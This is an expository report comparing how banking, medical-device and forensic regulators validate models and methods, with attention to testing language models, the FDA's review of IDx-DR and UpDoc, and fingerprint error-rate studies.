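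The case supports some of the 2026 changes and counts against others. JPMorgan had the organisational structure that SR 11-7 favoured, and its review was still poor, so the agencies are right that a separate department doesn't guarantee a good review. But the reviewers knew enough to see the danger in the spreadsheets. They seem to have lacked the influence to delay a model that the business wanted, and the older guidance covered how to give reviewers that influence in more detail. According to Orrick, SR 26-2 also drops the detailed discussions of VaR back-testing and checks on computer code, two of the checks JPMorgan most needed. Banks can still do both, and large ones surely will, but a validator under pressure can no longer cite federal guidance that describes them.

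### Why the new guidance leaves out language models

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as making a payment, as well as producing text). The only reason it gives is that they are new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes the regulators to mean that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and adds that banks still have to face the risks. The article in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful projects, but objects that the agencies withdrew the old framework without replacing it.

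Even without the footnote, SR 26-2's definition of a model would exclude some uses of language models. It covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and a paragraph about a borrower's prospects isn't such an estimate. If a language model extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and a conventional credit model uses that figure, only the credit model is in scope. But the credit model's validator is supposed to assess the quality of its inputs, so the validation should still cover the language model's mistakes.

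For anything outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management. They also promised, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned. In June, The Daily Record (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that AI was already coming up in every bank examination, though regulators were asking questions more than giving instructions.

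On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a more definite list of questions in *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the government's new term for AI. The OCC describes the document as mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, so it is the closest thing to a federal supplement to SR 26-2. Its sixteen components cover topics such as permitted use, human oversight, suppliers, testing and internal audit, and it gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and says that a human reviewed and approved it.

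Like V&V 40, the framework bases risk on what could go wrong and how much the bank delegates to the system, and gives little weight to the technology's sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents. Higher-risk uses may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

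Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It mostly describes what a bank "may" do. It treats the principles of model risk management as possibly instructive, and allows a bank to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system's nondeterminism and rate of change. It doesn't specify whether nondeterminism calls for more testing or permits less. The framework may still matter more in practice than its legal status suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically follow such guidance closely. Banks also have good reason to prepare answers to questions they know their examiners will ask.

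State regulators had acted first, through their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. On 16 September 2026 it published a similar resource for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders. The resource contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below the $30 billion mark, so it may reach many lenders that SR 26-2 isn't aimed at. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that the resource covers generative AI.

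British and Canadian regulators include AI in their general rules for models. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it is wide enough to cover a system that writes text. Independent validation is one of its five principles. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and applies to insurers as well as banks. Neither document sets out how to test a language model, but E-23 does cover generative models, which the American guidance SR 26-2 excludes.

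### Applying the three components to a language model

Suppose the bank now wants a language model to read a small company's accounts and bank statements and draft a credit memo, the short report a loan officer reads before deciding whether to lend.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest component to apply to a language model. In a simple credit model, each input has a weight that the validator can read. If each missed payment adds to the estimated risk, the validator knows that another missed payment can't improve any present or future applicant's score. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read a rule like that from them. The validator also can't rely on the model's own explanation, as Drapeau pointed out.

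SR 26-2 doesn't require a theory, even for the models it covers. Where theoretical analysis isn't practical, it suggests alternatives such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models. For a language model, it is probably most useful to ask whether there are good reasons to expect the whole configured system to work. A validator can check that the software sends the model every page of the accounts, that the prompt defines "income" as the bank does, and that the documents contain the answer. They can then change one fact at a time and run each version several times. The memo should change if an overdraft is raised from $2,000 to $20,000, but not if the owner's first name is changed.

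These tests provide evidence about the cases tested and others like them, but that evidence is less general than a weight that people can read. The bank therefore has to rely more on outcomes analysis, which is difficult because no true value arrives a year later to compare with the memo. Dividing the memo into parts helps, because some parts have something to check against.

| Part of the memo | What the validator can compare it with | When the answer is known |
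|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was $412,000 last year" | The company's accounts | At once |
| "Sales are seasonal" | The judgement of several underwriters who read the same accounts | Within days |
| Overall balance of strengths and weaknesses | Underwriters' marks against a written checklist | Within days |
| The lending decision that follows | Whether the borrower repaid | After a year or more, and only if the bank made the loan |

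The last row is the weakest measure of the memo, although it is the closest to ordinary outcomes analysis, because many other things determine whether a company repays. Suppose poor memos raise the default rate from 2% to 2.5%, which is serious for a lender. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank would need to compare about 14,000 loans made with the new memos and another 14,000 made without them. Checking the revenue figures in 200 memos against the accounts would take an afternoon. The middle rows depend on the underwriters, so the bank should first find out how often they agree with one another. If two underwriters give the same mark only 80% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as another underwriter.

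Like the language model, the credit model lacks some of the true values needed to check it, because the bank has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. For decades, banks have handled that gap by making assumptions about those applicants and occasionally lending to a few of them to see whether they repay. Validators document the gap and approve such models. They can do the same for a language model that writes memos, as long as they don't present the underwriters' grades as facts about the borrower.

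Model-risk specialists have published methods for doing this on a larger scale. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for systems that answer questions from a bank's own documents. Software generates test questions from across the whole collection, so that the test covers obscure topics as well as popular ones. It then scores each answer using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. People grade a sample of these answers, and the team uses their grades to convert the automatic scores into probabilities that a person would approve the answer. If people approved 70% of the answers that scored about 0.8, then a score of 0.8 means a 70% chance of approval. The team uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to estimate how uncertain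 that conversion is. It also checks whether performance holds up when the inputs vary, and looks for topics on which the system does poorly.

This is a form of outcomes analysis, with human approval as the outcome instead of a loan default. It is useful because experts can't grade every answer, but it has weaknesses. Embeddings may place "the fee is refundable" and "the fee is not refundable" close together, although the difference matters to the customer. Questions that software generates from a document also tend to have answers in that document, while many customer questions do not. The conversion from scores to probabilities holds only for answers like those that people graded, so the bank would have to repeat the grading when customers start asking about a new product.

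Ongoing monitoring carries over more easily, because the loan officers already read the memos and the bank can record what they correct. But if officers corrected 12% of memos in March and 4% in June, the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. The bank can find out which by having a second underwriter check a random sample of the memos that nobody corrected.

Sampling is poor at finding rare but serious errors, though. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring those as well as average performance. If one memo in 2,000 contains another company's accounts, a monthly check of 100 random memos has only about a 5% chance of including one. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the tax number in every memo with the one in the loan file would catch nearly all of them.

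## What must the maker of medical software show?

A company that makes medical software often has to get the FDA's authorization before selling it, whereas a bank can approve its own credit model and answer examiners' questions later. How much evidence the company must show depends on what it says the software is for and whether something similar is already on the market.

### How intended use sets the evidence

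Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for a program that serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, without being part of a physical medical device. The definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the FDA. A phone app that calculates insulin doses qualifies, but the code inside a pacemaker doesn't, because it is part of the pacemaker.

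Whether software is a medical device depends on its maker's intended use, whatever the technology. If a company sells a language model for drafting emails, the FDA doesn't regulate it. If another company puts the same model in an app and tells people with diabetes that the app will adjust their insulin, the app is a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The heart clinic's letter sorter is near the boundary. A program that books patients in the order their letters arrive does office work, but one that decides whose chest pain is urgent comes close to diagnosis.

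The intended use also determines what the tests must cover, much as the context of use does in the FDA's draft for drug companies. A company that claims its software can detect one eye disease, in adults with diabetes, from photographs taken with one type of camera has to test the software on such adults with that type of camera. It needs more evidence to add children or a second camera. The maker of a medical chatbot therefore has to start by claiming much less than the general-purpose model inside it can do.

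In its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation, the IMDRF divides the evidence into three parts. A valid clinical association means that the output has an established connection with the disease. Eye doctors have known for decades that certain visible damage to the retina can lead to blindness, so a company can cite their studies. Analytical validation shows that the software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output. It should find the damage in one photograph and find it again in a second photograph of the same eye. Clinical validation shows that the output achieves the intended purpose for the intended patients in ordinary care. Software that reads perfect photographs correctly will fail this part if family practice staff can't take photographs that good.

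The three parts are harder to apply to a language model. A chatbot that writes "go to hospital tonight" hasn't measured anything, so there is no body of research on what its output is associated with. The maker would have to show that the advice agrees with accepted medical practice for that patient. Analytical validation would also have to include repeated runs of the same input, which a conventional program hardly needs.

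### New devices and variations on old ones

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most use predictive rather than generative models, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Most of the devices went through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

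A company with no suitable predicate can ask for a De Novo classification if its device poses low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. In both procedures, the FDA looks for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

Once authorised, a De Novo device can serve as a predicate for others. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo pathway to authorise IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. In 2020 it cleared a competitor's program, EyeArt, as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, although EyeArt's maker still ran its own clinical trial. Using a predicate spares companies from proving the same things repeatedly. But the review concentrates on differences from the predicate, so a new component may get little testing if everyone regards it as another way of doing something familiar.

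### IDx-DR set its thresholds in advance

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the damage early, but the FDA estimated that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year when it authorised IDx-DR, software that lets a family practice do the screening. An employee photographs both eyes, and the software outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months. No doctor has to read the photographs, so the software's influence on the decision is high under V&V 40.

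Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described the trial in 2018 in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. The operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. The company froze the software before the trial began. An outside organisation handled the data, which mattered because Abràmoff had founded the company.

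For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scans of the retina's layers. Expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin scored these on an established severity scale without knowing the software's output. The company committed beforehand to two main endpoints, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% for "more than mild" retinopathy, so it couldn't look at the results and then decide what counted as good.

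The graders produced a complete reference result for 852 patients, and the software produced a result for 819 of them. It flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The investigators had sought out some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. After correcting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

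Both estimates exceeded their thresholds, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore didn't rule out a true sensitivity of 83%, and neither did the heart clinic's test of 100 urgent letters. The whole interval for specificity lies above its threshold of 82.5%. A company that sets a threshold in advance should also say whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to exceed it, because requiring the lower end to do so can take a much larger trial.

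The 33 patients without an answer also matter, because software that could decline every difficult photograph would look more accurate than it is. The investigators therefore reported the share of patients for whom the system gave a result, 96.1%, as a separate outcome. Testers of a language model should likewise report how often it refuses to answer and how often it gives an answer that the surrounding software can't read.

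When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set rules for all later software of this type. One rule requires clinical data on precision, meaning how much the output varies with the user and the camera. Frozen software of this kind should give the same answer to the same photograph, so the concern is that two employees may photograph the same eye differently. A language model would add another source of variation, because it can give different answers to the same input.

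The same design could test a nondeterministic model, as long as the question has a yes-or-no answer that graders can settle, as the Wisconsin graders could here. The trial measured only detection and didn't show that fewer patients lost their sight.

### What the FDA reviewed when it cleared UpDoc

On 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The company says patients talk to the app through language models. A clinician sets up a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the app calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks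 and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates insulin doses but takes its data by keypad or from a glucose meter. The FDA treated UpDoc as a dose calculator too, and put it under a regulation named after lung-function calculators. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, confirms that the company did no clinical testing.

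Despite the "Not applicable," the company did submit software and cybersecurity tests, along with usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that people could operate the app safely, and that the software documents were good enough for a product whose faults could lead to a wrong insulin dose. This is reasonable evidence for a calculator, because if the formula is right and the code implements it, the same readings will always produce the same dose.

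This is very little evidence about a language model, which neither document mentions. They refer to a "Conversation Service" and list voice and chat as a key difference from d-Nav. But they don't report how often the service records a spoken number wrongly, whether it enters the same sentence the same way every time, or what it tells a patient who asks whether to skip a dose. The confidential application may contain such results.

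These errors would matter because the dose depends on what the conversation service records. Suppose a patient says their blood sugar is 68, which is low, and the service enters 168. The calculator will process the wrong reading correctly and may raise the dose of someone who needs less insulin. By default, UpDoc can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 20 units would get at most 24. Such limits reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't measure how often mistakes happen.

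The FDA also approved a list of changes that the company may make without a new application, an arrangement that a later section covers. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, and the updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests. Requiring a perfect test score is sensible for a calculator but works less well for a component that fails at random. A conversation service that gets 1% of entries wrong would still pass a set of 200 tests about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

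Observers disagree about whether UpDoc counts as an authorised generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported later that year that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, cites UpDoc as proof that a narrow language-model function can get through a 510(k). Both positions fit the public record, because the FDA cleared a product whose maker says it contains a language model but published no assessment of that model. UpDoc's design is good because the language model doesn't do the arithmetic, but the clearance is almost no use as a precedent for how to test a language model.

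### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that discusses much greater demands on the model itself. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy and sets no expectations for future applications. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

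The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500 (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups argued that developers should be accountable for their tools' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

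For ordinary software, the FDA usually has companies test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. A generative device accepts open-ended inputs, and the FDA thinks the range may be too large for this to be practical, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Risk would determine how much evidence a device needs. The FDA places each function on a grid with two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on harm, while advice about chest pain ranks high,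 although both only direct the patient to act. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving drugs by itself for a stroke.

The axes closely resemble the model influence and decision consequence of V&V 40, with additions for conversation. A chat may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations from start to finish. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to this presumption and argues that the FDA should look at the actual path from output to treatment. A tool that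 prepares questions for a patient's next appointment does seem safer than one that tells a hurried doctor to change a drug.

UpDoc would have fared differently under the grid than it did in the 510(k) review. The FDA lists advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of high risk. It is also considering testing the final product as the user encounters it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Since a patient using UpDoc encounters the conversation and the dose together, this approach would weaken any argument a company could make that its language model only collects data and that fixed rules give the advice.

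### Ten things to test, then five ways to confirm them

The FDA would split the evaluation before sale into benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the finished product through large numbers of test cases outside patient care. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use those that suit its product's intended use and risk. The table gives examples of failures a tester might find in a hypothetical chatbot that advises patients about chest pain.

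| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | It reassures a patient whose pain has spread to the arm, or sends everyone with heartburn to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | A patient pleads with it, and it recommends a dose of an opioid |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | It gives a confident answer where guidelines conflict |
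| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | It suggests a drug that clashes with one the patient takes |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | It settles on heartburn without asking about breathlessness |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with quantities | It confuses milligrams with micrograms |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The patient can't understand the advice |
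| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | It changes its advice on a second run, or when the patient lists the same symptoms in another order |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | It misses more emergencies among patients who write in dialect |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | It cancels a hospital appointment without asking anyone |

One element covers nondeterminism, rewording and long conversations. That seems about right, though a company could also use its repeated runs of the emergency cases to learn whether the chatbot's errors are random or recurring.

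The FDA would expect the company to set its methods and acceptance criteria before testing, as IDx-DR's maker did. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A line in the FDA's discussion paper applies the same standard of independence to a language model used as a grader. Innolitics, which has lobbied for the FDA to accept such graders since 2024 and sells this kind of work, concludes that the agency would accept one that was independent and qualified. The discussion paper doesn't bind the FDA, but the line suggests that the agency hasn't ruled out such graders.

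Benchmarks can't show how people will use a product in a busy clinic, so the maker would next seek clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches. The heart clinic could use the cheapest, a retrospective evaluation, by running its system on last year's letters. In a shadow deployment, the system would sort this month's letters while the nurses worked without seeing its answers. This tests the scanner and search tool on the current mix of patients, but not whether nurses would trust the flags too much. For a chatbot, trained actors could play patients, which lets the tester stage a rare emergency without endangering anyone. Clinicians could also review the system's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from. The most demanding approach is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, which the FDA says might not be necessary for every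 device.

Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, thinks in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. This is partly right, but benchmarking checks much more than whether the builders implemented their design. It is closer to the IMDRF's analytical validation, and clinical confirmation is close to clinical validation. A company that knows the three-part test will find the structure familiar.

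### Which clinician should the model match?

Open-ended questions rarely have one correct answer. For many devices, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Depending on the intended use, the fair comparison might involve a clinician using the device.

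The choice of standard can change whether a program passes. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly caught about a third to three quarters of the cases that expert graders found in photographs. If the standard for IDx-DR had been the median ophthalmologist, a program with a sensitivity of 75% might have passed, though it would have failed the actual threshold of 85%.

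A comparison with the median clinician also leaves out who would otherwise treat the patient. Half of clinicians are better than the median, so their patients could get worse care from a device that only matches it, while patients with no clinician could gain from a device that falls well short of it. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA recognises this and asks whether testers should sometimes compare a device with what would happen without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care. That comparison is the fairest to patients in places without doctors, but it is easy to abuse. Almost anything beats no care, and a company that won approval on that basis could then sell its product to hospitals with plenty of specialists. Approving the device only for a narrow intended use would limit this abuse.

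### Do a model's abilities go together as a doctor's do?

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and says it was inspired by how medicine evaluates clinicians. A medical board can't test a student on every case they will face, so it asks hundreds of questions and infers from the answers how the student would handle other cases. The student then practises under supervision. Similarly, the FDA would benchmark a device, confirm its performance in realistic conditions and perhaps keep checking it after sale.

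An exam can predict how a person will handle cases it didn't include because human abilities tend to be correlated. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject usually did well in others, and psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. A doctor who can reduce the dose of one drug for a patient with failing kidneys can usually do it for another. A doctor who understands a typed letter will also understand it in a different font, so no examiner would think to test this.

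Language models show some of this pattern. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three broad abilities explained most of the differences in their scores. Those models are old now, but the result would be limited even for new ones, because it shows only that a model which beats others at one task will probably beat them at related tasks. A hospital needs to know whether a model that answers 95% of exam questions correctly can handle cases that weren't in the exam, and the model may fail on cases that a competent human would find easy. The drug company's risk-rating tool, which never gave its packaging site a high rating, had a gap of this kind.

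A test can easily miss such a gap, just as a bank's monthly sample of memos can miss a rare error. Even if a test of 200 letters includes one on a template that the model always misreads, the model loses only half a percentage point and still passes.

The analogy is still useful despite this, because testers can examine a model far more thoroughly than a person. A company can test a model on 10,000 questions, each in five wordings, with ten runs per wording. No board could ask a candidate for 500,000 answers. The company can also search for gaps by varying the template, the dialect or the order of the symptoms. The ten elements measure abilities separately, so testers don't have to infer a model's skill at arithmetic from how politely it responds. Testers still have to think of the right variations, and human experience is a poor guide to what will confuse a model.

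If a test is public, the model's training text may also include the questions and answers. The FDA names this contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. One remedy it raises is for independent organisations to keep test cases secret, as medical boards do.

The Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general ability that no test has shown. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. The two proposals are similar in practice, since the FDA would choose the elements of a competency assessment according to intended use. The Chamber's worry about the word is still reasonable, because a hospital told that a chatbot has passed a competency assessment may use it for tasks that nobody tested.

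### How good is good enough?

The FDA's paper contains no pass mark like the one a medical board publishes. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each region of the risk grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The Chamber wants clear criteria for placing a product on the grid, because two companies might describe similar products differently.

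A manufacturer should derive its acceptance criteria from design inputs, the requirements it writes down before it builds the product. Lenz's more fundamental objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these inputs for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz thinks the FDA should have addressed this question before discussing risk or test methods. The FDA does ask for advice on endpoints and sample sizes, so it recognizes that those questions are open.

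The FDA probably couldn't publish one pass mark for products as different as a rash adviser and a stroke system, but it could show companies how to derive their own. Suppose the chest-pain chatbot is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need an ambulance. The median clinician calls an ambulance for 94 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. The chatbot calls one for 97 of the 100 and for 270 of the others, so it misses three fewer emergencies but sends 180 more needless ambulances. Comparing it with the median clinician doesn't determine whether it passes, because it is better on one count and worse on the other. Before the test, the company would need to write down how many extra needless ambulances it will accept to avoid one missed emergency. The chatbot sent 60 for each one avoided, so it would fail if the limit were 50 and pass if it were 70.

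## What makes a forensic method valid enough for court?

In American courts, a judge, usually one without scientific training, decides whether the jury may hear a forensic result. No agency has to approve the method first, the way the FDA approves many medical devices. Under the law, the judge should consider how often the method is wrong. Until recently, nobody had measured that for many forensic methods. Fingerprint comparison is among the best measured so far.

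### The judge as gatekeeper

The legal test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and the manufacturer objected to their scientific experts. Until then, many courts had asked only whether specialists generally accepted a method, a test from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. The Supreme Court required federal judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the testimony. It suggested five factors: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

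The Court meant the factors as a guide and set no maximum error rate. In 1999 it extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who rely on skill and experience, a group that includes most forensic examiners. Most states now use a similar test, though some, including California, still look mainly at whether a method is generally accepted.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence turns the test into four requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also explicitly required the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. This was already the law, but Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these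 rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which the jury decides. If a bullet examiner had never taken a proficiency test, for example, a judge might have admitted the testimony and left the defence to raise the issue with the jury. Now the judge must first decide whether the examiner's opinion is reliable without such a test.

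"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It doesn't mean that a method can be wrong 49% of the time. The rule leaves the judge to decide what error rate is low enough, much as the FDA's drafts leave that decision to the company and the agency.

### What the President's scientists asked for

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It covered methods in which an examiner compares two samples, such as two fingerprints or a bullet and a gun, to decide whether they came from the same source. PCAST divided scientific validity into two parts that match the last two requirements of Rule 702.

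Foundational validity means that studies have shown the method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate. PCAST didn't require perfection, but it did require that all three had been measured and were high enough for the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method well and did so. The samples in the studies must also resemble those in the case, because a low error rate on clear prints is weak evidence of accuracy on a smudge on a plastic bag.

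PCAST insisted on measured error rates because nobody can interpret a match without them. A jury told that two prints look alike, for example, also needs to know how often prints from different people look that alike. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST accepted only black-box studies as evidence. In these studies, researchers give many examiners samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the right and wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The method also suits language models, because nobody can read the rule that a model or an examiner follows.

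Few methods passed. PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures (a separate section covers the software that interprets complex mixtures). It found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but with a false positive rate higher than many jurors would expect. Firearms analysis fell short because only one properly designed study existed, and bite-mark analysis was far from valid.

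### Testing the fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners had long testified that their method, properly used, made no errors. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for two weeks. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed with the match. Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's. The FBI reviewers had known the first examiner's conclusion, which could have biased them, just as seeing the word "routine" before opening a letter could bias a nurse.

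The mistake led the FBI to support a black-box study, which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues published in 2011 as *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a latent print, the partial mark a finger leaves on an object, and a clean print from a known person. Specialists chose many of the pairs to be difficult, including non-matching prints that a search of the FBI's national database had returned as close lookalikes.

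Examiners first decided whether each latent print was good enough to identify someone. When it was, they compared 4,083 pairs from different people and wrongly declared a match in 6 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also compared 5,969 pairs from the same person and wrongly excluded that person in 450, a false negative rate of 7.5%. Five examiners made a false positive error, while 85% made at least one false negative error. Examiners appear to accept more missed matches in order to avoid false ones, which suits a court better than a clinic.

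Six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. PCAST calculated one false positive in 604 definite answers, with an upper confidence limit of one in 306, and wanted juries to hear the upper limit. The only other study it considered adequate, by the Miami-Dade police, found a much higher rate, with 42 false positives in 995 definite answers, or one in 24. The Miami-Dade team thought most of those might be clerical errors. PCAST was reluctant to exclude them, with good reason, because a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison.

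The second study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), measured whether examiners repeated their own decisions. About seven months after the first test, Ulery and colleagues gave 72 of the same examiners 25 pairs they had already seen. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", and most of the variation was on borderline pairs, where the examiners weren't sure they had enough detail to decide.

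An examiner who changes one answer in ten is nondeterministic, and the European draft rule for medicine factories would reject a model that behaved this way. PCAST had both studies and still found the method valid. It treated the variation as something to measure alongside accuracy, and based its conclusion on how often examiners were wrong.

The retest also separates random errors from recurring ones. Examiners repeated none of the four false positives they saw again, though four cases are too few to rule out a substantial repeat rate. They repeated 30% of their false negatives. If those errors had been spread randomly across the pairs, the repeat rate would have been closer to the overall rate of 7.5%, so some pairs must have been especially misleading. In the 2011 study, other examiners judged the same pairs without knowing the first answer, and they repeated none of the six false positives.

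A laboratory that replaced both examiners with one language model would lose much of the protection that independent checking gave in this study, because a second run of the same model can't expose errors that the model repeats. Using a person or a very different model as the checker could restore some of that protection, but the laboratory would have to test whether the checker and the first model make different mistakes.

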